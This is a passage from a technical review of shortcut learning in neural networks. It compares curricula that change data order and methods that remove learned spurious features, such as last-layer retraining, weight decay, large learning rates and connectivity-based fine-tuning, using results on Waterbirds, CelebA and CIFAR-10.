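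The step size probably matters too. In the best Waterbirds runs, it was 0.01 during the warm-up and 0.0001 during the expansion. When it stayed at 0.01, worst-group accuracy ended at 85.4%, no better than after the warm-up. A run that lowered the step size but added no images would show how much the new images contributed. Adding images faster, at 50 per expansion, did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 88.1%, though average accuracy rose by a point.

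PDE shows that a small balanced set, with careful further training, can do better than a large skewed one. It leaves open whether a balanced start would protect a network through a long period of skewed training, because the selected networks were never trained on skewed data for long.

### A curriculum that stays balanced

In *Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO*, Barbalau (2024, revised 2026) also tries to delay the shortcut, but by choosing particular examples. A network of the same design first trains on the whole dataset for one epoch, and its losses serve as difficulty scores. The curriculum then starts with equal numbers of the easiest counterexamples and the hardest confirming examples. The shortcut is presumably faint or misleading in these hard confirming examples, so they should do little to teach it.

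On Waterbirds, which has 240 counterexamples, the first stage uses 48 examples of each kind, the second 96, and so on up to 240. Each stage lasts eight epochs. A final stage uses the whole dataset. Training throughout uses Group DRO, which multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss) after each step and rescales the weights to sum to one, so groups with high losses count for more.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
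|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Group DRO, easy examples first | 49.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Balanced curriculum, easy confirming examples first | 84.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% |
| Balanced curriculum, hard confirming examples first | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.5% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs. Reversing the order of the confirming examples changed the Waterbirds result by half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the 6.2-point gain over Group DRO therefore doesn't depend on that order, and its most likely source is the equal numbers of confirming examples and counterexamples. But the reversed version still grew in stages and began with the easiest counterexamples, so these may also have contributed. On CivilComments, the order of the confirming examples mattered more, accounting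 for 2.1 of the 2.9 points gained.

The easy-first scores are poor evidence that early exposure made the networks rely on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a network that classified purely by background would have a worst-group accuracy near zero, but the easy-first network got 49.4%. Its average accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary training, so it had learned the task badly in general. On CelebA, the easy-first network's average accuracy was 86.7% in every run, while it misclassified an entire group. A network that answered "not blond" for every portrait would produce this pattern, and it would have failed to learn hair colour whether or not it had learned gender.

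Like PDE, the method never trains the network on skewed data for long. Its final stage draws on all the data but still samples confirming examples and counterexamples equally. The method therefore tests how to order examples within balanced training.

The size of both gains also depends on the baseline. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of methods for data with unequal groups, reports 78.6% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, as does Barbalau. Deng and colleagues got 86.7% from this method, and Liu and colleagues listed 91.4%. The range of these figures is larger than either curriculum's gain over the baseline in its own paper, and the highest figure is above both curricula's results. Differences in tuning between laboratories are therefore large enough to hide or imitate the effect of a curriculum.

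### When the shortcut returns

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues tested a balanced start followed by shortcut-rich training. They laid artificial textures over images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each class its own texture and set the probability ρ that an image carried its own class's texture rather than another class's.

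With ten classes, the texture is uninformative at ρ = 0.1, not at 0.5. The number of bits of information it gives about the label is

log₂K + ρ log₂ρ + (1−ρ) log₂((1−ρ)/(K−1))

where K is the number of classes. A texture that matches only half the time still carries 0.74 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class.

Park and colleagues used this design in two ways. In one, they trained only a linear classifier on frozen image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. In the other, they trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet18 end to end, first at a chosen ρ and then on shortcut-rich data for up to 48 epochs. The table gives accuracy on test images whose texture belongs to the wrong class.

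| ρ in the first phase | Information in the texture | Frozen representations | End to end, after first phase | After 1 shortcut-rich epoch | After 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 bits | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 bits | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 bits | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 bits | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 bits | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

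In both columns for the first phase, the more reliable the texture was, the worse the networks did when it was wrong. The frozen representations did much better at intermediate levels of reliability, probably because pretraining had already made the objects easy to identify. These results can't show whether the order of the data matters, however, because the linear classifier trained in a single phase.

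Blurring or otherwise degrading the images could not replace breaking the correlation. When texture remained perfectly predictive in the degraded images, the frozen representations scored 5.6% and the networks trained end to end scored 0.0%. Degradation hides the object as well as the texture, and leaves the texture just as predictive.

The end-to-end networks lost their early protection quickly. After one shortcut-rich epoch, accuracy fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and the networks chose the class that matched the texture 82.7% of the time. The ranking of the five starting conditions was still visible after that epoch but had disappeared by epoch 48. Park and colleagues conclude that the correlation has to be broken during later training as well, because breaking it early is not a "one-time inoculation".

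In two simpler experiments, protection survived at least some later training. On artificial shapes with textures, a convolutional network that started with random textures finished with 81.2% accuracy when shape and texture conflicted, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training. On textured digits, after one epoch of shortcut-rich fine-tuning, a small convolutional network scored 63.3% if its initial training was at ρ = 0.25 and 3.2% if it was at ρ = 1. For a small attention-based network, the figures were 95.4% and 48.0%.

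The difference may come from how well the networks had learned the core feature before the shortcut arrived. In the two-class logistic calculation, a confirming example strengthens a new shortcut in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.5 for a network that has not learned the core feature and 0.0067 at a core margin of 5, about 75 times less. The CIFAR-10 networks were right on fewer than a third of the conflicting images when the shortcut-rich phase began, so they had little core margin to slow the learning of the shortcut. Shapes and digits are easier to learn, so networks trained on them may have had larger margins by then.

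A large margin delays when a network learns the shortcut but doesn't prevent it. Park and colleagues use "target" both for the later phase and for a perfectly reliable texture, so the later phase probably contained few or no counterexamples. If so, relying on the texture would always lower the loss a little, and no example would penalize it. A later phase at ρ = 0.95 would be a milder test and closer to the datasets that Deng and colleagues and Barbalau used.

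### Balancing throughout

*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers the opposite case, in which networks start on skewed data and finish on balanced data. Its balancing method is also relevant to what "balanced" should mean when counterexamples are scarce.

An obvious way to balance the data is to give confirming examples and counterexamples equal total weight. With 98 confirming examples and two counterexamples, each confirming example gets 2/98 the weight of a counterexample. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, accuracy on unbiased coloured digits rose steeply in the first few epochs and then declined. The network had memorised the few counterexamples, so their gradients became small and the confirming examples dominated again.

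Their alternative, gradient alignment, rebalances the weights at every step. Each example's pull is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the correct label, so the method multiplies the loss of each confirming example by

r = Σ(1 − p) over counterexamples / [γ · Σ(1 − p) over confirming examples]

γ is a setting close to 1, unrelated to the momentum coefficient. Suppose the network in the example has reached p = 0.99 on both counterexamples and 0.9 on the confirming examples. The sums are 0.02 for the counterexamples and 9.8 for the confirming examples. Under the fixed weights, the confirming examples now have ten times the influence of the counterexamples. With γ = 1, gradient alignment cuts the weight of the confirming examples by a further factor of ten, which restores the balance.

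| Accuracy averaged over groups or on unbiased data | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.98, fixed weights | 87.9% | 79.2% |
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.98, gradient alignment | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds, fixed weights | 86.0% | 78.8% |
| Waterbirds, gradient alignment | 87.9% | 87.7% |

These runs used the true labels for confirming examples and counterexamples, and the Waterbirds data had equal numbers of each bird type. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem with balanced batches. The network learns the small groups quickly, but it has not yet seen most images from the large groups, and these supply most of the later gradient. Their 224-image warm-up avoids this in another way, because its confirming examples are as few and as easy to memorise as its counterexamples.

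Gradient alignment helped even when counterexamples were rare. On coloured digits with only 30 counterexamples among about 60,000 images, it reached 53.9%, compared with 22.9% for fixed weights and 14.1% for ordinary training. With 180 counterexamples, the three methods reached 68.0%, 56.0% and 32.8%, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues then tested order directly. They trained a small network with three hidden layers on coloured digits at ρ = 0.98 for 200 epochs and changed only the first 100:

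| Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–200 | Accuracy on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 73.6% |
| Confirming examples only | Gradient alignment | 80.9% |
| Counterexamples only | Gradient alignment | 87.5% |
| Gradient alignment | Gradient alignment | 89.1% |

Both special orders did worse than balancing the data throughout, and starting with the shortcut did worst. All three runs had the same kind of training in the second half, so recency cannot explain the ranking.

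Differences in exposure to counterexamples might explain the gap. The shortcut-first network saw none for half of the run, so it had only half as many epochs to learn from them. Training a network with gradient alignment alone for 100 epochs would test this. If it also scored about 81%, the shortcut-first phase was useless but harmless. If it scored close to 89%, the phase did damage that 100 epochs of balanced training could not repair. The comparison between the two special orders has the same weakness, since one network trained on the scarce examples in every epoch and the other only in the second half.

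The shortcut-first phase was also unusually severe. It contained no counterexamples, so it could not produce the informative errors that the argument for early exposure depends on. Han and colleagues, who also worked with coloured digits, found that starting from a biased network helped greatly. Both results can be right because the baselines differed. Han and colleagues compared the biased start with a fresh network under a resampling rule designed for a biased network, while Zhao and colleagues compared theirs with a balancing method that works well from the first step.

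### Why the studies disagree

The table compares these experiments with the two main shortcut-first studies, Lee and colleagues' language-model curriculum and Rubruck and colleagues' bug-sorting task.

| Study | Best order | Starting weights | Data in the last phase | Same total exposure? | Group labels in training | Counterexamples available | Choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
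| Deng and colleagues, Waterbirds | Balanced first | Pretrained | Almost balanced at the chosen checkpoint | No | Yes | 240, about half of them in the warm-up | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Barbalau, Waterbirds | Balanced in growing stages | Pretrained | Balanced | No | Yes | 240 | Worst-group accuracy |
| Park and colleagues, CIFAR-10 end to end | Uninformative texture first, but only briefly | Probably random | Shortcut-rich for all runs | No | Set by design | Up to 90% of the first phase | Fixed number of epochs |
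| Zhao and colleagues, coloured digits | Balanced throughout | Random | Balanced for the three orders | No | Yes | About 1,200 | Best epoch on unbiased test data |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama on MNLI | Shortcut first | Pretrained | Counterexample-rich or shortcut-rich, depending on the order | Roughly, for the two opposite orders | No | 261 for the word-overlap shortcut | Ordinary validation accuracy |
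| Rubruck and colleagues, bug networks | Rule first | Small random weights | Exception-rich or rule-only, then an equal block in the control | Yes | Set by design | 60 of 240 trials, from two exceptions | End of training |

The data in the last phase explain much of the apparent contradiction in the "best order" column. Networks mostly did well if they finished on balanced or counterexample-rich data, whether or not they had started with the shortcut, and mostly did badly if they finished on shortcut-rich data. The shortcut-first curriculum of Lee and colleagues is therefore more similar to the balanced curricula of Deng and colleagues and Barbalau than its name suggests, since none of them finishes on strongly skewed data.

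Lee and colleagues' reversed curriculum and Rubruck and colleagues' main comparison both confound order with recency. If the total data are fixed, a network trained on counterexamples first must be trained on confirming examples last.

PDE has a different confound. Ordinary training used all 4,795 Waterbirds images, while the chosen PDE networks used about 270, so the two differ much more in their training data than in its order. The gap of about 20 points between them is therefore weak evidence about the effect of order. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the networks had the same last phase but trained with counterexamples for different numbers of epochs. Park and colleagues also gave every network the same final phase, but that phase was always shortcut-rich. They could therefore show that early protection fades, but not whether early harm does.

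The choice of checkpoint can also bias a comparison. A researcher who selects by worst-group accuracy can stop PDE before shortcut-rich data undo its benefit. Selecting by ordinary validation accuracy, as Lee and colleagues did, does not protect against this and may favour a network that uses the shortcut. Two researchers could train identical networks and report opposite effects of data order because they stopped at different times.

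Pretraining may also change the effect of early exposure. In a pretrained network, early exposure mostly affects how much weight the network gives to features it already has. In a network that starts from random weights, the same exposure can determine which features form at all. Results from Llama and a three-layer digit network could therefore differ even if both experiments are sound.

### An experiment that would separate order from recency

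A simple model shows how large the recency effect can be even when early training leaves no permanent trace. In each phase, the weight on the shortcut moves 90% of the way from its current value to the best value for that phase's data. The best value is 0.8 on skewed data and 0 on balanced data, and the weight starts at 0.

- Skewed data first, then balanced: the weight rises to 0.72 and falls to 0.072.
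- Balanced data first, then skewed: the weight stays at 0 and rises to 0.72.

The final weights differ by a factor of ten, although the total data are the same and the model has no lasting memory. In general, if a and b are the best weights for the two kinds of data and d is the fraction of the distance to the best weight that remains after each phase, the final weights under the two orders differ by (a − b)(1 − d)². Each later phase that both networks share multiplies this difference by d. After one shared balanced phase the weights are 0.007 and 0.072, and after two they are 0.0007 and 0.0072.

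The effect of recency therefore fades during shared training, while a lasting effect of order would level off above zero. Rubruck and colleagues added one extra balanced block, which cut the rule-first advantage from 6.3 points to 4.0. One block is too few to tell whether the remaining 4.0 points come from recency or from a lasting effect of order. If each further block shrank the advantage by the same proportion, it would fall below one point after four more.

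A fuller test could use coloured digits with 1,200 counterexamples. The skewed block would present 11,760 confirming examples and 240 counterexamples. The balanced block would present 6,000 of each, showing every counterexample five times. Four groups of networks would then differ only as follows:

| Group | First block | Second block | Shared final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-first | Skewed | Balanced | Yes |
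| Balanced-first | Balanced | Skewed | Yes |
| Shuffled | Both blocks mixed together | Both blocks mixed together | Yes |
| Final phase only | None | None | Yes |

Before the final phase, the first three groups train on the same 24,000 examples, 26% of which are counterexamples. The fourth group, which trains only in the final phase, is the control that Zhao and colleagues' experiment lacked. If the shortcut-first networks do better than the shuffled ones but no better than this control, early exposure has only done less harm than the alternatives.

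Each group should go through the final phase twice from the same saved weights, once with balanced data and once with skewed data. The balanced run tests whether an early shortcut does lasting harm, and the skewed run tests whether early balance gives lasting protection. Both runs should continue until accuracy on new counterexamples stops changing, with measurements along the way. The decodability of the shortcut and the core feature is also worth recording.

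Several details could bring the confound back. Step sizes usually shrink during training, which gives the first block more influence than the second, so both blocks need the same schedule. The researchers should clear the optimiser's momentum before the final phase, or the last block will carry over into it. They should compare networks after a fixed number of steps, not at each one's best checkpoint. Each set of starting weights should appear in all four groups, with enough repetitions to measure the spread between runs. They should then repeat the whole experiment from pretrained weights, since an order effect in fresh networks might vanish in networks that already represent the core feature.

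## How far a learned shortcut can be undone

A network can stop relying on a shortcut and still encode it. Most remedies reduce reliance on the shortcut but leave it almost as decodable as before, which could matter if the network is later trained on new data or given unusual inputs.

### The shortcut in a network that no longer needs it

Qiu and colleagues tracked both quantities in networks trained on their Boolean data. To measure decodability, they refitted the last layer and correlated its answers with the shortcut, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect reading. They also summed the weights of the neurons that had specialised in the shortcut.

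In the parity experiment described earlier, the shortcut stayed decodable at high ρ long after the network had learned the core feature, but faded at ρ near 0.6. The weights of the shortcut neurons likewise stayed large at high ρ in both the hidden and last layers, even when the researchers added a regularisation penalty to the loss, but declined near 0.6 as the core feature grew. In both cases, the shortcut stopped growing once the network's answers agreed more with the core feature than with the shortcut.

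By the earlier margin calculation, the shortcut still lowers the loss slightly while the data stay skewed, and its best value is zero only when the data are balanced. Its persistence therefore does not show that the network was stuck. To find out whether a shortcut is hard to remove, researchers have to change the data or the training method.

### Retraining only the last layer

The cheapest such change leaves almost the whole network alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

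1. Train a network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze everything else.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-out images, keeping the whole of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
4. Record the frozen network's features for these images and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

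The balanced set is small compared with the number of features, so the regression includes an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
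| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. However, it also trains on that set, while most competing methods use it only to choose settings.

A new last layer can only combine features that the frozen network already computes, so these networks must have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by testing Waterbirds networks on birds cut out and placed on plain grey:

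| Training images | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| ρ = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| ρ = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a counterexample recognised birds well once the background was removed. All four networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so much of their knowledge of birds probably predates the shortcut. The network in the last row could not have learned to link backgrounds with labels, yet its worst-group accuracy on normal images was about as low as that of the network trained at ρ = 0.95. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause errors without any shortcut, so low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has learned one.

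The researchers also trained networks without ImageNet weights, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut. The core feature, in the bottom half, was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. At ρ = 1, where the shortcut always matched the label, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three cases. Fitting a new last layer with DFR restored high accuracy for digits and clothing but failed for cars and trucks, where the shortcut was far easier to learn than the core feature. At ρ = 0.99 and 0.95, DFR came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three cases.

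Qiu and colleagues attribute the method's success to the separation of neurons described earlier. In their networks, refitting the last layer sharply lowered the outgoing weights of shortcut neurons relative to those of core neurons. The gain was largest early in training, when the core margin was still small and the shortcut made up more of the total score. Even refitting on the skewed training set brought some improvement when they used a strong ℓ1 penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on held-out data worked much better than reusing training data, probably because a network that has memorised its training counterexamples produces misleadingly good features for them.

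Refitting the last layer helps less when the existing features strongly favour the shortcut. Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape. On images where the two conflict, a network trained on ImageNet followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training all the weights on such images gave 81.4%.

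### Core information lost before the last layer

A network can also discard useful information before its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov measured where in the network the loss occurs. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies side by side. The first copy learned from skewed images, in which the shortcut matched the label in 127 of every 128 cases and was random in the rest. The second shared the first copy's early blocks, but its later blocks learned from clean images, in which the shortcut carried no information about the label. If the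 early blocks had kept everything useful about the core feature, the second copy should have done as well as a network trained entirely on clean images.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, starting from ImageNet weights. The last two columns, calculated by adding up the contributions of individual blocks, show how much of the extra error caused by the skew remained when only the later blocks learned from clean images.

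| Dataset | Error, clean training | Error, skewed training | Extra error left, clean last layer | Extra error left, clean last two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digit watermarks | 4.3% | 25.3% | 24% | 5% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 33% | 5% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 20% | 4% |

Cleaning the last layer removed most of the damage but left about five percentage points of extra error on Waterbirds. Cleaning the block before it too removed almost all of that extra error. The earlier blocks had therefore kept most of what the network needed, and the next-to-last block had lost part of it. This supports Hameed and colleagues' decision to use features from all layers.

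The shortcut itself was spread more widely. Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained a single block on clean images and all the others on skewed ones. On CIFAR-10, training the best block this way removed 66% of the extra error in ResNet-18 and between 49% and 76% in three other architectures. The best block differed between architectures, and the features that encoded the shortcut formed earlier for watermarks than for gender in CelebA. A fixed rule about which layer to edit is therefore unlikely to work everywhere. These blocks learned from clean images throughout training, so the figures indicate where the damage arises but are only indirect evidence of how well a later repair would work.

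### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Other remedies act on the whole network. One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Truong and Truong (2026) argue in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* that it can eventually move a network off a shortcut. Their theory assumes that a solution built on the shortcut and one built on the core feature both fit the training data perfectly, and that the shortcut solution has larger weights. The loss then favours neither, so weight decay slowly pulls the network towards the core-feature solution.

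Let V be the sum of the squared weights, η the step size and λ the strength of weight decay. In their analysis, each step multiplies V by about 1 − ηλ, so after t steps it has shrunk by a factor of e^(−ηλt). Going from the shortcut solution's size V_sc to the core solution's size V_st therefore takes a time of order

T ≈ (1/ηλ) · log(V_sc/V_st)

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a shortcut solution ten times as large, this is about 23,000 steps. Doubling the decay halves the delay, and a shortcut solution a hundred times as large only doubles it. (For optimisers that shrink the weights faster, a larger rate replaces ηλ.)

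Truong and Truong tested the three regimes the theory predicts on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders. The border colour matched the class at ρ = 0.95, and they measured accuracy on images without borders.

| Weight decay λ | Prediction | What happened to V | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Shortcut persists | Grew and stayed large | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Delayed switch to the core feature | Peaked, then fell by up to 22% | 55–58% |
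| 0.5–1.0 | Too much decay to learn | Fell by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The size of the weights matched the prediction, but accuracy did not. Networks in the weak regime, which were predicted to keep the shortcut, were at least as accurate as those in the intermediate regime. ResNet-18 fitted the theory better. With a standard normalisation layer, its accuracy was highest at λ = 0.1 (78.1%), compared with 73.9% at λ = 0.01 and 74.7% at λ = 1.

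Truong and Truong also varied the reliability of the border at λ = 0.1:

| ρ | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the network learned nothing usable about the objects when the border always indicated the correct class. The trend agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence for this mechanism because the shrinking core gradient would produce the same trend without weight decay.

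The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has larger weights. The main argument requires the shortcut solution to have them, but the explanation of why networks find it first implies that its weights are smaller. Memorisation might reconcile the two. A border detector needs only small weights, but a network that relies on it must also memorise the counterexamples to fit the training set, which requires larger ones. If so, weight decay would favour the shortcut at ρ = 1, where there are no counterexamples to memorise. Truong and Truong did not test this.

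Several other results limit the theory's practical value. On CIFAR-10, the delay did not shrink in proportion to 1/λ. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength of decay, and on CelebA the weakest decay did best. A ResNet-18 with a different normalisation layer lost 67% of V, close to the standard network's 66%, but reached only 50.5% accuracy. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network has dropped its shortcut. The regularised networks of Qiu and colleagues, which kept their shortcut at high ρ, are further evidence of this.

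### Large learning rates

The learning rate, or step size, has better experimental support. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at different constant rates until they fitted every training image. Across several architectures and datasets, larger rates gave higher accuracy on unbiased test data, until the rate was so large that training became unstable. On coloured digits at ρ = 0.975, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50, according to the paper's supplement.

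Their explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. The network then makes very confident errors on counterexamples, and these errors come to dominate the loss. The earlier two-class calculation shows why this would weaken the shortcut. At ρ = 0.975 there are 39 confirming examples for each counterexample, and the two groups' pushes on the shortcut cancel at a margin of 3.66.

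| Shortcut margin | Upward push from 39 confirming examples | Downward push from one counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.65 | 0.88 |
| 3.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Small steps bring the margin to the balance point, where it stays until the core feature grows. A large step can overshoot to a margin of 6, where the downward push is ten times the upward one. The overshoot itself weakens the signal for the core feature, since the two pushes add up to only 1.09 there, compared with 1.95 at the balance point. But the next large step may weaken the shortcut considerably, and the confirming examples then contribute to the core gradient again. Barsbey and colleagues similarly describe these large updates as resetting the part of the network that carries the shortcut.

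In the ResNet18 experiments, accuracy on unbiased data correlated very strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from counterexamples during training. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the learning rate also affects many other things. Each run used its learning rate from the first step, so the experiments show that a network can abandon its shortcut within a single run, but they do not test whether raising the rate would repair a network that has already been trained.

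### Fine-tuning on data without the shortcut

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tried to repair networks that had already been trained. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with a position that depended on the class, and trained networks on data in which 90% of the images had a box. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes and tested them in four ways. The last column shows how often a network predicted the class indicated by the box when the photograph belonged to a random class, so lower is better.

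| Repair method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Followed the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Last layer only | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

The network fine-tuned at a small learning rate looked reasonably well repaired on images without boxes. On images with boxes, it still followed the box about nine times out of ten. The fine-tuning data contained no boxes, so the network's response to them caused no errors and training did not correct it.

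The poor result for the last layer has the same cause and doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, whose balanced data included many counterexamples. Removing the shortcut from the data corrects the network much less than training it on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Lubana and colleagues connect the failure to the shape of the loss surface. Take the weights before and after fine-tuning, θ₁ and θ₂, and test the networks on the straight line between them:

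θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The two networks are linearly connected if the loss along this line never rises above a straight interpolation between the losses at its two ends. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that networks without such a connection, even after reordering equivalent neurons, must rely on different features. Fine-tuning at small or medium learning rates usually left the networks connected, and both networks responded to boxes in similar ways. A large learning rate broke the connection and made the network insensitive to the box, but the researchers warn that it may also destroy much of what made pretraining useful. The connection also broke when every original training image had a box, because the network had learned nothing reusable about the objects.

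Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately breaks the connection. One extra loss term raises the loss at random points on the line, and another pulls each class's average representation for images with boxes towards its average for images without them. The method therefore needs examples of the shortcut as well as clean data. It worked well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With boxes in 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the repaired network still followed the box 46.0% of the time.

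### Bringing a suppressed shortcut back

In Lubana's experiment, putting the box back in the image was enough to expose the shortcut. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, looked for shortcuts that stay hidden even on ordinary counterexamples. Their test changes the network's internal activity and keeps its original last layer:

1. Within one class, such as waterbirds, find the direction in the network's features that separates images with different backgrounds.
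2. Remove half of any overlap with the direction that separates the classes themselves.
3. Skip the class if the direction separates the backgrounds poorly or rests on too few images.
4. For each test image, increase the feature component along this direction and let the original last layer classify the result.

If h is an image's feature vector, μ the average for its class and P the projection onto the chosen direction, the altered vector is

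h′ = h + βP(h − μ)

At the default β = 2, the image's deviation from its class average along that direction triples. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this change. SpuCoDogs contains photos of small and big dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
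| Balanced training from ImageNet weights | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| DFR | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |

A-NegGrad+ is an unlearning method that Lu and Ji adapted to make the shortcut harder to predict from the features within each class. On CelebA, it had the second-best score among these methods before the test and lost almost half of that score afterwards. Networks trained on balanced data from the start lost at most three points on any dataset. On CelebA, DFR and Group DRO reached similar accuracy to balanced training but lost more than 20 points. Methods with similar accuracy on counterexamples can therefore differ greatly in how easily the shortcut returns.

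Measuring how well the background could be decoded would not have revealed these differences. Within each class of Waterbirds, a linear classifier could decode the background with 85.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 84.6% on average after the repair methods. The repairs changed how the networks used the background but hardly affected whether they encoded it.

Disturbing the features along random directions caused almost no loss of accuracy, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But tripling a component is a severe intervention. On CelebA, the average loss was 32.2 points at β = 2 and only 4.2 at β = 0.25. The loss also fell to 1.9 points when Lu and Ji removed all the overlap with the direction that separates the classes. The shortcut may influence the answer through that overlap, or the overlap may mean that the test partly moves images directly towards the other class.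 The test doesn't show that any of these shortcuts would return on their own.

Lu and Ji report two figures for DFR on Waterbirds that cannot both be right: 72.1% worst-group accuracy after the change, and shortcut errors on 55.4% of counterexamples. With two classes, every error on a counterexample is a shortcut error, so a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% would limit that rate to 27.9%. This makes DFR's Waterbirds result uncertain but doesn't affect its CelebA result.

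Lu and Ji also removed most of the vulnerability without erasing the shortcut, by refitting the last layer of the A-NegGrad+ networks on both normal and altered features. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy on altered features rose from 34.4% to 74.8%, and on normal features from 70.6% to 79.2%. On CelebA, however, accuracy on normal features fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

### What a readable shortcut means for later behaviour

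High decodability is weak evidence about how a network will behave on data like its current test set. Some of that decodability may predate the shortcut, since a network pretrained on photographs can probably tell water from land before it is trained on any Waterbirds images. The useful baseline is therefore decodability before training on the skewed data.

Whether the shortcut can still be decoded matters more if training continues. If the shortcut helps on the new data and its neurons are still active, the last layer can start using them at once. A network without such neurons would first have to develop them, so a repaired network might pick up the shortcut faster than one that never learned it.

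None of these experiments measured the speed of relapse. A direct test would take repaired networks and networks trained only on balanced data, match them for accuracy on counterexamples and amount of training, and then train both on the same skewed data. The amount of training matters because networks can lose plasticity as training goes on. The difference in relapse speed may be small for very easy shortcuts. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a single shortcut-rich epoch undid most of the benefit of starting with uninformative textures.

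## Features that early training shuts out, and path dependence

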